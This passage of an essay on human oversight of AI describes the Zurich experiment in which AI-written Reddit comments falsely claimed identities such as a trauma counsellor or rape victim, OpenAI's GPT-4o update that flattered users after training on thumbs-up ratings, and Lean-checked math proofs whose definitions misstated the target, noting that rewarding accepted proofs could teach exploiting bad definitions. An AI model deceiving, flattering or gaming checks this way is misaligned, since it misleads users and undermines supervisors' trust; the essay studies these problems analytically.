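On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its writer a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there.

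AI models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model picked the best, and a researcher checked it before it went up. In one version, the models also received a guess at the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a short summary the researchers wrote before the experiment ended, describes the results. They commented on 1,061 posts and analysed the 478 that people hadn't later deleted.

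| Who wrote the comment | Comments that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal information | 18% |
| AI without personal information | 17% |
| AI trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% |
| People | 3% |

The human figure includes many hasty replies, but the AI with personal information also did better than 98% of the forum's most successful human arguers. The Decoder reports a lower overall rate of about 8%, or 137 deltas for 1,783 comments. The comment count presumably includes comments on the deleted posts.

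The researchers report that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. This doesn't establish that no one suspected it, because someone who did could have just stopped replying, and the researchers couldn't ask people what they had noticed without revealing the experiment.

The users had asked for counterarguments, so they knew that someone was trying to change their minds, and those who awarded a delta publicly acknowledged that the argument had affected their view. But they apparently did not realize who, or what, was arguing with them.

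They also missed many lies. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. Readers can't check whether a stranger really is a trauma counsellor the way they can check an argument about teachers' pay. Some of the deltas may therefore have rewarded false testimony rather than better reasoning, and we can't tell how many.

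The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only after it ended. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that AI accounts had posed as a rape victim and as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and that nobody had consented to take part. The moderators complained to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher but said the risks were minimal and the findings important. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and that its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

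These objections also limit what anyone can learn from the experiment. The released comments don't show which model or method produced each one, so other researchers can't check the comparison, and they couldn't ethically repeat the experiment. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether the forum's members would keep trusting that they were talking to people. If they don't, participants in any later study there will be much more suspicious.

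### The flattering ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explains how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

One of the changes was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the new model did well on the company's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Like the raters who approved more wrong answers after training, these users gave OpenAI favourable feedback on a worse model.

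Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off". They worried mostly about its tone and didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. The company released the update anyway. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thinks its biggest mistake was to trust test results and user ratings over the testers' judgment.

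OpenAI has since said that it will block a release based on such impressions, even if the measurements look good. That seems sensible, as long as the testers don't raise too many false alarms.

The public noticed quickly after the update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. Wccftech's *OpenAI pulls back ChatGPT update after users flag overly sycophantic behavior* reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had meanwhile admitted that the model had become "too sycophant-y and annoying".

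Most users may still not have noticed. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if one in 10,000 had complained, that would have been 50,000 people. Users could also compare the responses they got. Someone may well believe lavish praise for their business plan, but not after seeing ten worse plans get the same praise.

The change was also sudden and crude, and people remembered how ChatGPT had behaved the week before. If a model became slightly more flattering every month, its users might have nothing to compare it with. A supervisor working alone on confidential questions would have no crowd of users to compare notes with, and often no earlier version that she knew to be sound.

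### Mathematicians and 722 manuscripts

Professional mathematicians are about as well equipped as anyone to judge an argument by a stronger reasoner. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day, it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (such as a plus in place of a minus). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

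A sign error is among the simplest mathematical mistakes, yet this one survived whatever checks OpenAI had made before publishing. The three withdrawals out of 722 give only a minimum for the number of seriously flawed papers, since mistakes found within a day are likely to be the easiest to find. OpenAI had revised more than a dozen other manuscripts by 8 October. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge, says mathematicians will need years to make sense of the release.

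For many of the papers, though, nobody has to check the argument line by line. OpenAI said that it had formalised the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, about 42%, in Lean, a language for writing proofs as a kind of computer program. A small, well-tested piece of software checks that every step follows from the ones before, so a proof fails the check if a step depends on a wrong sign.

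This spares the human judge almost everything that people in the earlier experiments found difficult. She doesn't have to follow the proof, assess the prover's ability or notice a weak step, and confident wording doesn't affect the software's result. As in the prime-counting game, it doesn't matter how much stronger the prover is than the judge.

She still has to check that the theorem in the code is the one she cares about. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！* (梦晨, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site QbitAI, describes a dispute over this point. OpenAI had published a 37,000-line Lean disproof of a conjecture that the mathematician Alain Connes made around 1980. Mathematicians can build an algebraic structure from a group, which is roughly a collection of symmetries. Connes conjectured that if a group meets two conditions, no different group will produce the same structure. OpenAI's model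 constructed two different groups that produce the same structure.

A day later, J. L. Nielsen, a researcher in Kansas, objected that one of the two groups doesn't meet the conditions, and that the code must therefore define something differently from the conjecture. Running Lean again couldn't settle this, because Nielsen wasn't disputing that the steps followed from the definitions. To make his case, he had to trace the definitions from a group defined around line 13,700 to the main theorem near line 37,000. Checking what a proof is about can therefore take a lot of work, though still much less than checking every step.

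Mistakes of this kind are common enough to matter. 梦晨 cites an audit that produced 4,833 findings across five widely used collections of Lean problems, including theorems that were true only because they applied to nothing. All of them had passed the machine check. A developer who rewarded an AI system for every proof that Lean accepts could end up training it to find badly written definitions.

Most questions that supervisors face can't be stated in Lean. Developers can sometimes prove that a program meets a written specification, but no one knows how to write a specification of what makes an AI system safe to release. Even with a proof, someone has to decide whether the proved property is the one that matters, and the AI system may well argue about that too.
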